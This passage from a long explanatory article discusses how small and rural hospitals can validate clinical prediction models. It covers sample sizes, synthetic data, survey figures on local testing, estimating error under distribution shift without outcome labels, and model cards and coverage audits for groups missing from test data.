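One simple check is the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions. With n admissions and a readmission rate p, the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is about √((1 − p)/(np)). If 15% of patients are readmitted, a hospital needs about 2,200 admissions to know the ratio to within 10%. The standard error of the slope is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p) × v), where v is the variance of the predicted log-odds. For a well-calibrated index with an AUC of 0.63, v is about 0.22, so at the same readmission rate a hospital needs about 13,600 admissions to know the slope to within 0.1. This is close to the requirement that Brown and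 colleagues calculated for the urban hospital. Estimating the slope takes more data because it describes how risk changes between low-risk and high-risk patients, and this index gives most patients similar risks.

With 905 admissions, the smaller rural hospital could measure the ratio to within about 16% and the AUC to within about 0.05. That is enough to discover that the index hardly works there, but not to recalibrate it reliably.

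The time this takes depends on how common the outcome is. The usual rule of thumb for a test starts at 100 cases. At its 2024 rate, the smaller hospital would have 100 readmissions in about five months. For a test of a sepsis model, collecting 100 cases would take it almost three years if 2.2% of its admissions involved sepsis, as at the safety-net hospital in the Epic study.

Groups within a small hospital are even harder to assess. If 5% of the smaller hospital's patients belonged to a group missing from the training data, it would see about 79 of them a year, of whom 12 would be readmitted. A model that flagged nine of those 12 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 43% to 95%. The local test does at least include the group, though with too few cases, and the hospital can narrow that range by collecting more cases over time or by combining its results with those of similar hospitals.

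### Whether synthetic patients can fill the gap

Brown and colleagues also tested whether hospitals could make up the shortfall with synthetic patients, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. They lacked some of the readmission index's inputs, so they used a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. In each region they merged hospitals of similar size into four sites. They trained a model to predict death in intensive care on 2014 patients from the main site, corrected it for the others using more 2014 patients, and tested it on patients from 2015. They scored each correction by its distance from perfect calibration:

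distance = √(intercept² + (slope − 1)²)

Apart from the main sites, three sites in the Northeast and one in the South had too few patients to meet the guidelines. The table gives the distances for those four, where lower is better. The generators were trained on data from all the sites in the region and then produced records for each of these small sites.

| Data used for the correction | South, site 3 | Northeast, site 1 | Northeast, site 2 | Northeast, site 3 |
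|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site only | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| All sites pooled | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Own patients | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Own patients, oversampled | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic, from a generative adversarial network | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Synthetic, from a variational autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Synthetic, from a Gaussian copula | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.40 |

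Brown and colleagues conclude that the two neural-network generators (the adversarial network and the autoencoder) were the most effective, except at the third northeastern site, where they report that a mixture of synthetic and oversampled records did best. The generators beat the copula, a simpler statistical method, but at all four sites the best result in the table came from real patients alone. Oversampling alone made almost no difference anywhere, which supports the simpler explanation of the Tennessee results.

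A repeat of the simulation used randomly chosen individual hospitals. In the table of results, the autoencoder did best at three of the six smaller hospitals, by 0.10 at most, and data from the hospital's own patients gave the best results at the other three. For the southern hospitals, the text lists more successes for the generators than the table shows.

A generator trained only on a hospital's few hundred records can't add information about that hospital, because its output comes entirely from those records, assumptions built into the program and random numbers. The assumptions may smooth out some noise, but they can't reveal a kind of patient missing from the records. A generator trained on several hospitals' records can add information about the other hospitals' patients. That helps only if the local patients resemble them, which is one of the things a local test is meant to check.

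Counting synthetic or copied records as real ones also exaggerates certainty. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so a hospital that expanded 905 records to 15,299 would calculate confidence intervals about four times too narrow. Brown and colleagues did not use synthetic patients to test models, and they warn that this would require separate checks. A small hospital can use information from larger ones more openly by averaging its own correction with the pooled one, giving its own more weight as it collects more data.

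### How many hospitals test locally

Most of what we know about local testing in the United States comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes how Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed the 2023 responses. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to do both. Nong said rural hospitals were buying models "off the shelf".

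The US government's figures for 2024 look much better. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored it after launch. But these percentages include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. If we count only hospitals that tested all or most of them, the improvement since 2023 is smaller:

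| Tested all or most models for | 2023 | 2024 | Rural, 2024 | Urban, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 60% | 75% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 50% | 61% |
| Performance after launch | not asked | 58% | 51% | 62% |

Rural hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI at all (56%, compared with 81% of urban hospitals). Belonging to a larger organisation made more difference than location. Only 41% of independent hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in multi-hospital systems.

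The real rates of local testing may well be lower. The survey counts any evaluation that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital can truthfully answer yes if its parent organisation tested the model almost entirely on patients at a big urban hospital. In Tennessee, pooling data this way hid the rural hospitals' problems. The figures are also self-reported and don't show how many patients each test included or whether the model passed.

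Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that those that didn't respond were more often small, independent and rural. Analysts give extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found in the same year's answers that about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models.

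The newest national figures cover use but not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were about eight percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, with no clear difference for generative AI. The most common use of generative AI was writing notes from recorded consultations. Testing such a system takes more staff time than counting readmissions, because someone has to compare the notes with what was said. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals separately about evaluation of generative AI, so national figures on evaluation may follow.

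About 56 million Americans live in rural areas, but little research has been published on AI in rural hospitals. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural American health care from January 2010 to April 2025. They screened about 2,600 papers and found 26 that qualified, none on generative AI. Twelve described databases and other infrastructure, and 14 described predictive models. Only one of those 14 validated a model at a different geographic location, and only four reached the deployment stage. Half of the 26 papers mentioned a lack of reliable data, and eight mentioned a lack of data-science expertise. Where studies found a statistically significant difference between urban and rural patients, the models did better on urban patients.

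### Who could test on behalf of small hospitals

The National Rural Health Association (2026) argues that rural facilities often lack the expertise to check vendors' claims or validate a system properly, and it wants vendors and the federal government to take on much of this work. In a February letter to the US health secretary, it asked for mandatory validation on representative rural patients and for rural studies before any large-scale deployment. It also asked for federal money for national datasets that include rural patients, official recognition of accredited evaluators, and pilot schemes such as "Rural AI Centers of Excellence".

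The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a Microsoft-sponsored e-book, acknowledges that many rural hospitals have too few patients to adapt outside models. Yet it advises the hospitals themselves to question vendors' claims, try each tool on a small scale and require every tool to be revalidated annually. By the earlier calculation, the smaller Tennessee hospital could use a year of admissions to check the index's predicted total of readmissions to within about 12%, but it could not check the calibration slope with any precision.

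Vendors could run many of these tests themselves. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of rural hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records. That company could run the same test at every customer's site without needing a data scientist at each. However, the vendor has a stake in the result, and the National Rural Health Association warns that rural hospitals often lack the bargaining power to audit how vendors train their models. Publishing each site's results in a format that outsiders can check would partly address the vendor's conflict of interest.

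A shared assurance laboratory would be more independent. It would test different vendors' models on data from many hospitals and publish the results, so small hospitals would not need their own experts. But for a hospital that contributes no data, the result is only another external validation.

A regional network of rural hospitals could test a model on its members' patients. Twenty hospitals with 900 admissions a year each would have 18,000 in total, more than any of the Tennessee hospitals needed, and no large urban hospital would dominate the total. Hospitals that can't share records could use federated methods, which send calculations between sites and leave the records where they are. A network should still report results for each member, since the index ranked patients much better at one of the rural Tennessee hospitals than at the other.

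Some of the groundwork exists. All 12 infrastructure projects in Brown and Davis's review combined data from several sources, but only one aimed to let institutions share data, and nine did not mention AI as a current or future use. Richwine and colleagues point to the Health AI Partnership, which has a practice network for healthcare organisations. They also suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build their capacity to use AI. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that this $50 billion programme is about to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve care there. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) describes the work of an Oklahoma researcher who wants investment in facilities that can't afford to evaluate AI.

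With money and shared expertise, a site would still need to know what happened to each patient. A hospital can count its own readmissions, but a clinic that refers people with suspicious scans to a distant specialist may never learn the diagnosis, so it would have no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions.

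## Estimating performance without outcome labels

Statisticians have shown that a clinic can sometimes estimate a model's error rate without knowing its own patients' outcomes. Some clinics never learn their patients' diagnoses, and others learn outcomes too late, since checking predictions of five-year cancer survival takes five years. These clinics still have their patients' ages, symptoms and test results, and can run the model on them. To estimate the error rate, a clinic combines these records with cases from the source population whose outcomes are known. The estimate depends on an assumption about what the two populations have in common, and the clinic usually can't check that assumption without the missing outcomes.

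### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for a patient's recorded inputs and y for the outcome. The source population has the distribution p(x, y), and the target population has q(x, y). Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk:

q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)

A clinic in a town full of retired people might differ from a city hospital in this way. Under label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the people who have it:

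q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)

This is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Sparse joint shift allows the outcome to change together with a few of the inputs, x_S. The remaining inputs, x_R, must have the same distribution among patients who match on both:

q(x_S, y) ≠ p(x_S, y), but q(x_R | x_S, y) = p(x_R | x_S, y)

For example, a rural clinic might have older patients and more heart failure, while 80-year-olds with heart failure have similar blood results everywhere. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that label shift is a special case of this kind of shift, as is covariate shift confined to a few inputs.

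Real differences may not fit any of these patterns. For instance, primary care patients with a low Wells score were more likely to have a blood clot than hospital outpatients with a low score, so the assumption of covariate shift does not hold for a model that uses only that score.

### Reweighting the source cases

Suppose covariate shift does hold, and let r(x) be the model's error rate among patients with inputs x. Patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both populations, so r(x) is also the same in both. The error rate in the target population is then

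Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source population, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). Analysts can estimate this ratio, called the importance weight, from the inputs alone.

Take 1,000 labelled cases from a hospital where 90% of patients are under 65, and a clinic where only 40% are.

| | Under 65 | 65 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Source cases | 900 | 100 |
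| Errors | 36 (4%) | 12 (12%) |
| Share of source | 90% | 10% |
| Share of target | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.444 | 6 |
| Weighted errors | 16 | 72 |

The model made 48 errors in 1,000 cases, which is 4.8%. The weighted count is 88, so the estimate for the clinic is 8.8%.

This estimate is less certain than the original one because it depends mostly on 100 older patients. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

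(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

The margin of error grows from 1.3 points to 3.9.

With dozens of inputs, there are too many kinds of patient to count each one. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell source records from target records and convert its output into weights. Amoukou and colleagues propose EPA, which chooses weights that are as equal as possible while making the weighted source resemble the target. It divides each input, and the model's predictions, into ten bins and matches the share of cases in every bin. They tested it on 292 covariate shifts created from three datasets on income, credit and health, and on US census data from different states and years. When the model's true error on the census data rose by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average and the classifier method's by 16.7.

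The 292 shifts could not test how EPA handles an absent population. Amoukou and colleagues made each shift by splitting a dataset in two by a single input, such as age, and then moving a random 10% of the second part into the source, so the source always contained some people from the target population.

Label shift requires a different weight, q(y)/p(y), which is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the target outcomes. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at the source. Under label shift, those rates also apply at the clinic. If the model flags 24% of the clinic's patients, the share who are sick, π, must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20% and the error rate is 12%. If the model flagged only 5% of patients, π would be negative, so the label shift assumption must be wrong. But any rate between 10% and 80% gives a possible value of π, even if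 the disease looks different at the clinic and the assumption is false.

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend this approach to continuous outcomes. In 1,000 simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true average outcome about 96% of the time with their estimated weights, but only 22% of the time with a poor guess at the weights. They generated the data with label shift built in, so the simulations test the calculation but not whether label shift holds in real data.

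### Patients with no counterpart in the source

Now suppose that a fifth of the clinic's patients are children and the hospital treated only adults. The weight for a child is 0.20/0, which is undefined, so importance weighting gives no estimate for the clinic as a whole. The method requires overlap, meaning that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

A program may not report this problem. It calculates weights only for source cases, and none of those are children, so it never divides by zero. If the adults at the clinic have the same age mix as before, the weights of the 1,000 source cases add up to 800. Many programs then rescale the weights to add up to 1,000, which returns the estimate to 8.8%, a figure that covers only adults.

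Some methods do reveal the gap. If every patient at the clinic were a child, no set of positive weights on the hospital's adults could match the clinic's average age. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) notes that the search for weights then fails to converge. EPA instead matches the closest average the source can produce, and an analyst who sees this adjustment knows that something is missing. But if only a fifth of the clinic's patients are children, adults alone may well match its average age, and the gap would then go unnoticed. Matching more detail makes this less likely, although a source with many older patients and many diabetics may still contain no older diabetics.

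No other method could reliably estimate the error rate for children from the same data. Suppose two clinics have identical patient records, but the model is right about every child at the first and wrong about every child at the second. The source cases and the clinics' inputs are the same, so any method must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 50% would be off by 50 percentage points at each clinic, and any other estimate would be further off at one of them.

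Machine-learning theorists have proved related results about training a model for a new population. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider three assumptions: the two populations have similar inputs, some single model does well on both, and covariate shift holds. They prove that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success. In such cases, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the trained model can have a more than 50% chance of an error rate above 50%. The 2010 paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one and ruins it in the other. More data may not be a practical remedy, because Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions,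 the number of cases needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

### When the same inputs mean something else

Importance weighting can also fail when every kind of patient appears in the source. Suppose a city hospital orders a blood test for 80% of its patients and skips it for the 20% who look well. The model is wrong about 10% of the tested patients and 2% of the untested ones. A rural clinic is hours from the nearest laboratory, so it orders the test only for the sickest 20%. Weighting gives an estimated error rate for the clinic of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, lower than the hospital's 8.4%, because most of the clinic's patients are untested and their records look like those of healthy city patients.

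Many of the clinic's untested patients are in fact moderately ill. If the model is wrong about 10% of them and 15% of the tested patients, the true error rate is 11%. The calculation shows no sign of a problem, because all the weights are finite and the effective sample size is about 308 per 1,000 source cases.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure in a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, they made inactive users more common. In another, they simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of users. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true score.

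| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with a labelled one and uses that record's label, so it works when only the recording process has changed. Importance weighting was almost exact when behaviour changed, but after a recording fault it was less accurate than assuming nothing had changed. Choosing between the methods required knowing why the data looked different, which the inputs alone could not show.

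### Using the model's confidence, or a second model

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average over the new patients estimates the model's accuracy, so an average of 92% means that about 92% of the answers should be right. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so analysts adjust the probabilities until their average matches the measured accuracy on held-out source cases, and hope the same adjustment works on the new patients.

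A single adjustment to a model's confidence may not suit every diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate adjustment for each class and combined several measures of confidence. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings using natural and medical images, they report estimation errors 43% lower than those of earlier methods for real-world classification, and more than 50% lower for segmentation (outlining structures in an image). They focus on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner protocol, rather than on new kinds of patients.

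Thresholded confidence is a variation on this method. If the source error rate is 5%, the analyst finds the confidence level that 5% of source cases fall below. If 12% of the clinic's cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate there is 12%.

Another approach is to train two models on the same data from different random starting points, then estimate their error rate from how often they disagree about new patients. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Two pneumonia models that both rely on signs of which hospital a patient is in could agree and both be wrong.

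*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on 18 test sets of digits, photographs and satellite images. The paper's own method, FRAP, compares the model's answers with a blend of those answers and those of a general-purpose vision-language model. The table gives the gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

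| Method | Average gap | Largest average gap on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 14.9 | 31.3 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 23.6 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 12.4 |

An average gap of 6.5 points is large for a clinic that must decide whether a model's error rate is 5% or 10%. When Li and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with random output, FRAP's average gap rose only to 8.1 points. Most of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from something other than the vision-language model, and an analyst could easily miss that this model was useless for a particular population.

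None of these methods can reliably reveal an absent population. A classifier assigns a confidence to any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and two models can agree about such an image by chance or because of a shared tendency.

A more cautious way to use disagreement is to train a second model, or critic, to agree with the first on source cases but disagree with it as often as possible on target cases. The resulting disagreement is a pessimistic estimate of the error. *ODD* (2025) makes the estimate less pessimistic by separately treating the region where source and target overlap, and assuming that the model does no worse there on the target than on the source. That assumption held approximately in the paper's randomly generated datasets, but it would fail at the clinic that seldom orders the blood test.

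An evaluator can also learn from many examples how a model's accuracy changes as its data change. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, generated 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images with deliberate alterations, such as different lighting or vaguer wording, for less than $1,000. They trained an evaluator to predict a model's accuracy from the difference between its outputs on old and new data. For models it had not seen, its estimates were off by about 3.7 points on average, compared with at least 9.6 for competing methods. For models that return only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the error was 4.7 points. The evaluator depends on new data differing from old data in ways that resemble the generated alterations, and it would still produce an estimate for a rural clinic whose data differed in other ways.

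Choosing between models is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models across three changes of hospital without using the new hospitals' labels. The best rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose which model to test, but the top model might still be too inaccurate to use.

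### When only some source patients have outcomes

Source outcomes may also be incomplete, because hospitals learn a test result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this and covariate shift. One way to do this is to build a second model that predicts the first model's error, m(x), from a patient's inputs, and average its predictions over the target patients. The other is to weight each source patient who has an outcome by q(x)/p(x), divided by the chance that a similar patient would get the test. For example, if doctors test a fifth of young patients, this division multiplies the weight of each tested young patient by five.

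Their estimator combines the two:

estimate = average of m(x) over target patients + weighted average of (actual error − m(x)) over source patients with outcomes

The second term corrects errors in m(x). The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in m(x) and in the weights, so if both are about 10% off, the bias is roughly 1%. Statisticians call such estimators doubly robust.

The name refers to mistakes in fitting those two parts, and not to failures of the underlying assumptions, of which there are four:

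1. Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Covariate shift holds.
3. Every kind of source patient has some chance of being tested.
4. The source and target overlap, with a limit on how large the weights can be.

Ulichney and Coston note that the available data cannot directly test the first two.

The researchers trained a model on patients from one hospital in the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They then estimated its error at three other hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and their estimator was the least biased of four at all three hospitals. They didn't know the true error for real outcomes, such as an abnormal troponin level (a sign of heart damage), because many patients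 never had the test. For one heart-failure marker, methods that ignored the difference between hospitals gave much lower error estimates at two of the three hospitals.

In simulations that deliberately broke the assumptions, every estimator became increasingly biased if an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcomes, or if patients with the same inputs had different risks in the two populations. The first problem occurs, for example, when a rural doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey but doesn't record that reason.

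### Bounds and explicit assumptions

An analyst who doubts that risks are exactly the same in both populations can assume a limit on how much they differ and calculate a range. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this for a hospital that must choose between two survival models before its patients' outcomes are known. The comparison uses Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The hospital chooses a number, γ, that limits how far the log-odds of survival may differ between similar source and target patients.

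Suppose an old model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of surviving five years and a new model gives them 80%. If a share m of the group survives, the new model's Brier score minus the old one's is 0.15 − 0.2m, so the new model is better if more than 75% survive. Among similar source patients, 85% survived. Setting γ to 0.2 allows the group's odds of survival to be between 0.82 and 1.22 times the source odds, so m could be anywhere from 82% to 87%. The new model is better throughout that range, by 0.015 to 0.025, and would still be better unless the group's odds of survival were nearly half below the source odds.

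Calculating a range for each model separately and then subtracting gives a difference between −0.045 and 0.006, so either model could be better. Calculating the ranges separately allows the same patients to have a different survival rate for each model.

In simulations with γ at 0.2, the joint calculation chose the better model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the amount of source data, and the worse one in at most 0.1%. Separate ranges identified the better model in only 7% to 20%. In the remaining runs the method deferred; few of the other methods have a formal way to indicate that the evidence is insufficient. On real data from patients with breast cancer and childhood kidney cancer, later outcomes never contradicted any choice it made. But the hospital cannot estimate γ from its own inputs, and Choi and colleagues' method still requires overlap. Its 95% intervals also covered the true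 value less than 95% of the time, and only 79% to 86% of the time when 70% of source patients had incomplete follow-up.

A range can be as misleading as a single number if the groups differ in a way the analyst did not allow for. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (2026) tested a range that contained the true value 92% of the time when its assumptions held, but only 0.3% to 15.3% of the time under three of four departures from them. One of those three was a difference in how many people had an unrecorded exposure.

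Developers who don't yet know where hospitals will use a model can calculate a worst-case subgroup bound, the highest average error in any group that makes up at least a share α of the source population. They sort patients by r(x) and average it over the worst share α. In the earlier example, the worst tenth has an error rate of 12%. The worst sixth, which includes all the older patients and some younger ones, has an error rate of 8.8%. This equals the weighted estimate because the largest weight was 6. If covariate shift holds, the bound covers any target population in which no kind of patient is more than 1/α times as common as in the source. This excludes any population containing a group absent from the source, whatever the value of α.

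For patients outside the overlap, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% as far as the data show. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) bounds treatment effects by combining an ordinary estimate where overlap holds with worst-case bounds where it doesn't. At the clinic with children, the adults contribute 7.0 points to the overall error rate (80% of 8.8%) and the children contribute between 0 and 20, so the overall rate is between 7.0% and 27.0%. This interval is calculated in the same way as the one for a missing share of the population, but with a reweighted error rate for everyone else.

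Experts can narrow the range if they state their assumptions. If the clinic could accept an overall error rate of 10%, the system's error rate for children would have to be below about 15%. Paediatricians can debate whether that is likely, and anyone who disagrees can see how the conclusion would change.

### Altering cases, and choosing which new ones to label

Analysts can sometimes test the effect of a suspected difference by reproducing it in cases whose outcomes they know. For the distant laboratory, they could take the city hospital's records, delete the blood test for all but the sickest patients, run the model again and count its mistakes. Leest and colleagues similarly recreate each detected data fault in labelled records. The method works only for differences that someone has noticed and can describe. Invented records of children would be less useful, because the adult data can't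 be used to check whether the invented outcomes are realistic.

Collecting new outcomes is the most direct remedy, and the clinic may not need many. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program used at Meta that checks whether labelled cases resemble the population of interest. If weighting can't close the gap, the program marks the result as unreliable and recommends fallbacks, including labelling more cases where they are lacking, narrowing the population or calculating how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. Its measures include the effective sample size and the difference in each input's average. It measures coverage as the number of labelled cases divided by the size of the population, so a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that all the children were missing.

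The first labels should go to the group that contributes most to the uncertainty about the overall error rate. At the clinic, that group is the children, because the model's unknown error rate for them could change the overall rate by up to 20 percentage points. Suppose the clinic pays for 100 randomly chosen children to see a specialist and finds that the model was wrong about 15 of them. The model's error rate for children is then probably between 9% and 24%. The estimate for the whole clinic, previously a range from 7.0% to 27.0%, becomes 10.0%, plus or minus about 3.4 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the older adults, so the next labels should go to them.

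The clinic should choose cases to label at random within each group. Labelling only the cases the model is least confident about would overstate its error rate and miss the confident mistakes that a shortcut produces. If staff want to label some kinds of case more often than others, they can set the sampling rates in advance and weight the results accordingly. Darmon and colleagues note that these weights are correct by construction, which may not be true of weights estimated from the data.

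Evaluators may not know which group is missing. A classifier trained to tell source records from target records can help identify it, because the target patients it classifies most confidently often have no counterpart in the source data. Reading a few dozen of these patients' records may show what they have in common.

The clinic should also label some patients who have counterparts in the source data, because their outcomes can show that the covariate shift assumption is false. Based on the source data, the clinic would expect about six errors among 50 of its older patients. If the specialist finds 15, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the clinic should stop relying on the weighted estimate for its other patients too.

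## Stating who was tested and limiting use to them

If the clinic cannot pay for specialist diagnoses, the system's error rate for children stays unknown. Advocates of disclosure think developers should say so in writing and regulators should approve the system only for the kinds of people in the test data. Otherwise, a doctor who sees an overall error rate of 5% will reasonably assume that it applies to the child she is treating, and using the system on that child would be an experiment the parents have not agreed to.

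Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a document called a validity case, in which an institution states the claim it wants to rely on, the evidence for it, and the limits of that evidence. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the institution must narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made. They argue that uncertainty need not prevent every use, but should restrict uses that would be justified at some of the values the evidence allows and unjustified at others.

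The clinic's data are consistent with a range of error rates, and at most of those rates it would be indefensible to let the system decide which children go untreated. Using it to choose which child a specialist sees first could be acceptable if the specialist will see all the children that week anyway.

### What goes on a model card

The usual format for such disclosure is the model card, a document of one or two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed for every released model. It has nine fields:

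| Field | What developers write there | What a reader can learn about an absent group |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Nothing |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and out-of-scope uses | Whether the developer expects the group to use the system |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the developer measured | Whether a whole factor, such as skin type, went unmeasured |
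| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty | Nothing |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Who is missing, if the description is detailed |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Who is missing, if the description is detailed |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Nothing |
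| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Possible harms, if the developer thought of the group |
| Caveats and recommendations | Other concerns, including relevant groups missing from the test data | That the group is missing, if the developer checked |

Mitchell and colleagues define groups as categories "present in the evaluation data instances". Developers break down their results by these groups, so a group with no test cases has no row in the results table, which looks complete without it. Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to explain any difference between the factors that matter and the factors they measured. But a developer who reports results by age has no difference to explain for that factor, even if nobody in the data is over 80. Only the model card's last field includes a question about missing groups, and it is one of several suggested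 questions.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles. Both the training data and the test data come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The card's caveats include the data's lack of information on race and skin type. The card mentions celebrities only under ethical considerations, next to a statement that the developers inferred no new information about them. No caveat covers people who aren't famous, although the suggested uses include describing photographs to blind people.

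The second example is a model that detects toxic comments. It was tested on synthetic sentences made by inserting terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" into templates. The test showed that the first version performed poorly on those terms. However, it covered only comments that mention a group, so the model might still misjudge comments that the group's members write in their own dialect.

### Finding out who is missing

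Developers can fill in the last field reliably only if they have looked for missing groups. A coverage audit does this by comparing the test data with a count of the people who will encounter the system:

1. Define the target population and count it, using a census or a register of the service's users.
2. List the characteristics that could affect accuracy, such as place, age, language, equipment and type of clinic.
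3. Count the people and the test cases in each category, and in combinations of categories that are likely to matter.
4. Record every category that contains people but no test cases, along with its share of the target population.

Which characteristics matter depends on the system. Language is critical for software that summarises consultations. It matters less for a model that analyses photographs of the eye, unless patients can't follow the instructions and the photographs come out blurred.

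Combinations matter because a dataset may contain village patients and handheld cameras but no village patient photographed with a handheld camera. But nobody can fill every combination. Four districts, five age bands, three languages, three cameras and three types of clinic make 540 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 patients would average fewer than four patients per combination.

A category can be empty by chance, even if the data source excludes no one. If a group makes up a share p of the target population, a random sample of n people will include none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2,000 test patients, a group with a share of 0.05% would be missing 37% of the time. For a group with a share of 0.5%, the chance is less than one in 20,000, so the developer should look for another reason, such as a hospital that never sees such patients.

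The count may also be incomplete. A service register omits people who have never used the service, and they may be the ones a new screening programme is meant to reach. A census includes more of them but usually has no medical details.

### A card with rows for people nobody tested

Suppose a developer has a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. A health district wants to use it on the 10,000 people on its diabetes register. The developer tested it on 2,000 hospital patients, of whom 232 had disease serious enough for referral. An invented card for this district might include the following table:

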